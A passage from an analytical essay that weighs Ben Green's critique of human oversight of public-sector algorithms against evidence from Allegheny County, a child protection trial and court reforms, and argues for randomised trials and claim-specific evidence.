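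If the agency plans to combine the two, it would have to test how people use the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Afterwards, the agency would monitor the officials' decisions, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

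### Is the alternative better?

The Allegheny results count against Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges that staff there overrode many errors, but treats this as an exception. The exception is notable because the county requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. The later child protection trial adds to the evidence that trained officials with their own information can use a score well. Unlike the judges Green cites, the Dane County judge was usually more lenient than the recommendation. Whether overrides help or harm seems to depend on the office, so the claim that oversight generally fails is no better supported than the claim that it generally works.

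Green's point about legitimacy still holds, because workers can correct some wrong scores without settling whether a county should score families at all. As Green notes, successful oversight could even make that question harder to raise, because the agency can say that the system has a working safeguard.

A more general reply is that Green compares oversight with the protection people hope for, when the practical alternative may be officials deciding alone, and their decisions can be poor. In the child protection trial, more children were later hospitalised for injuries in the control group, where teams worked as they always had. Blocking the tool would have left every family with decisions made that way. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes, such as hiring more staff, improving its records or changing its rules. That is fair, but the agency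 may not do any of these.

Waiting for evidence can also lead to avoidable errors, as can adopting a tool without a test. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 12% of them wrong. If a tool would reduce that to 9%, delaying it for a year means 300 avoidable errors. If the tool would raise it to 14%, using it for a year means 200 extra errors. The office doesn't know in advance which applies, but it can find out by using the tool in a randomly chosen half of its cases. It then gives up half the possible benefit and takes half the risk.

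The child protection trial was an experiment of this kind, so it supports Green's proposal even though it weakens the argument behind it. The county could show that its workers made better decisions with the tool because it had a randomised group of families for comparison. Most offices that cite human oversight as a safeguard have no such evidence. Laboratory tests would be a sensible step before a trial, especially where someone could lose their home because of an error, though results from members of the public may not apply to officials who know the work.

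A single successful trial would not be enough either. An evaluation of Kentucky's reform in its first months would have found that judges were releasing more people, but missed their later return to old habits. The supplier of a language model may also replace the version the office tested. The office would then have to repeat at least part of the test, which could be expensive for a small council.

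The evidence an agency needs also depends on what it wants to claim. A trial might show that a tool reduces errors overall even though caseworkers miss most of the errors it makes. That could justify using the tool, but not telling the public that caseworkers will catch its mistakes. To support that claim, the agency would need to measure how many of the tool's wrong proposals caseworkers correct.
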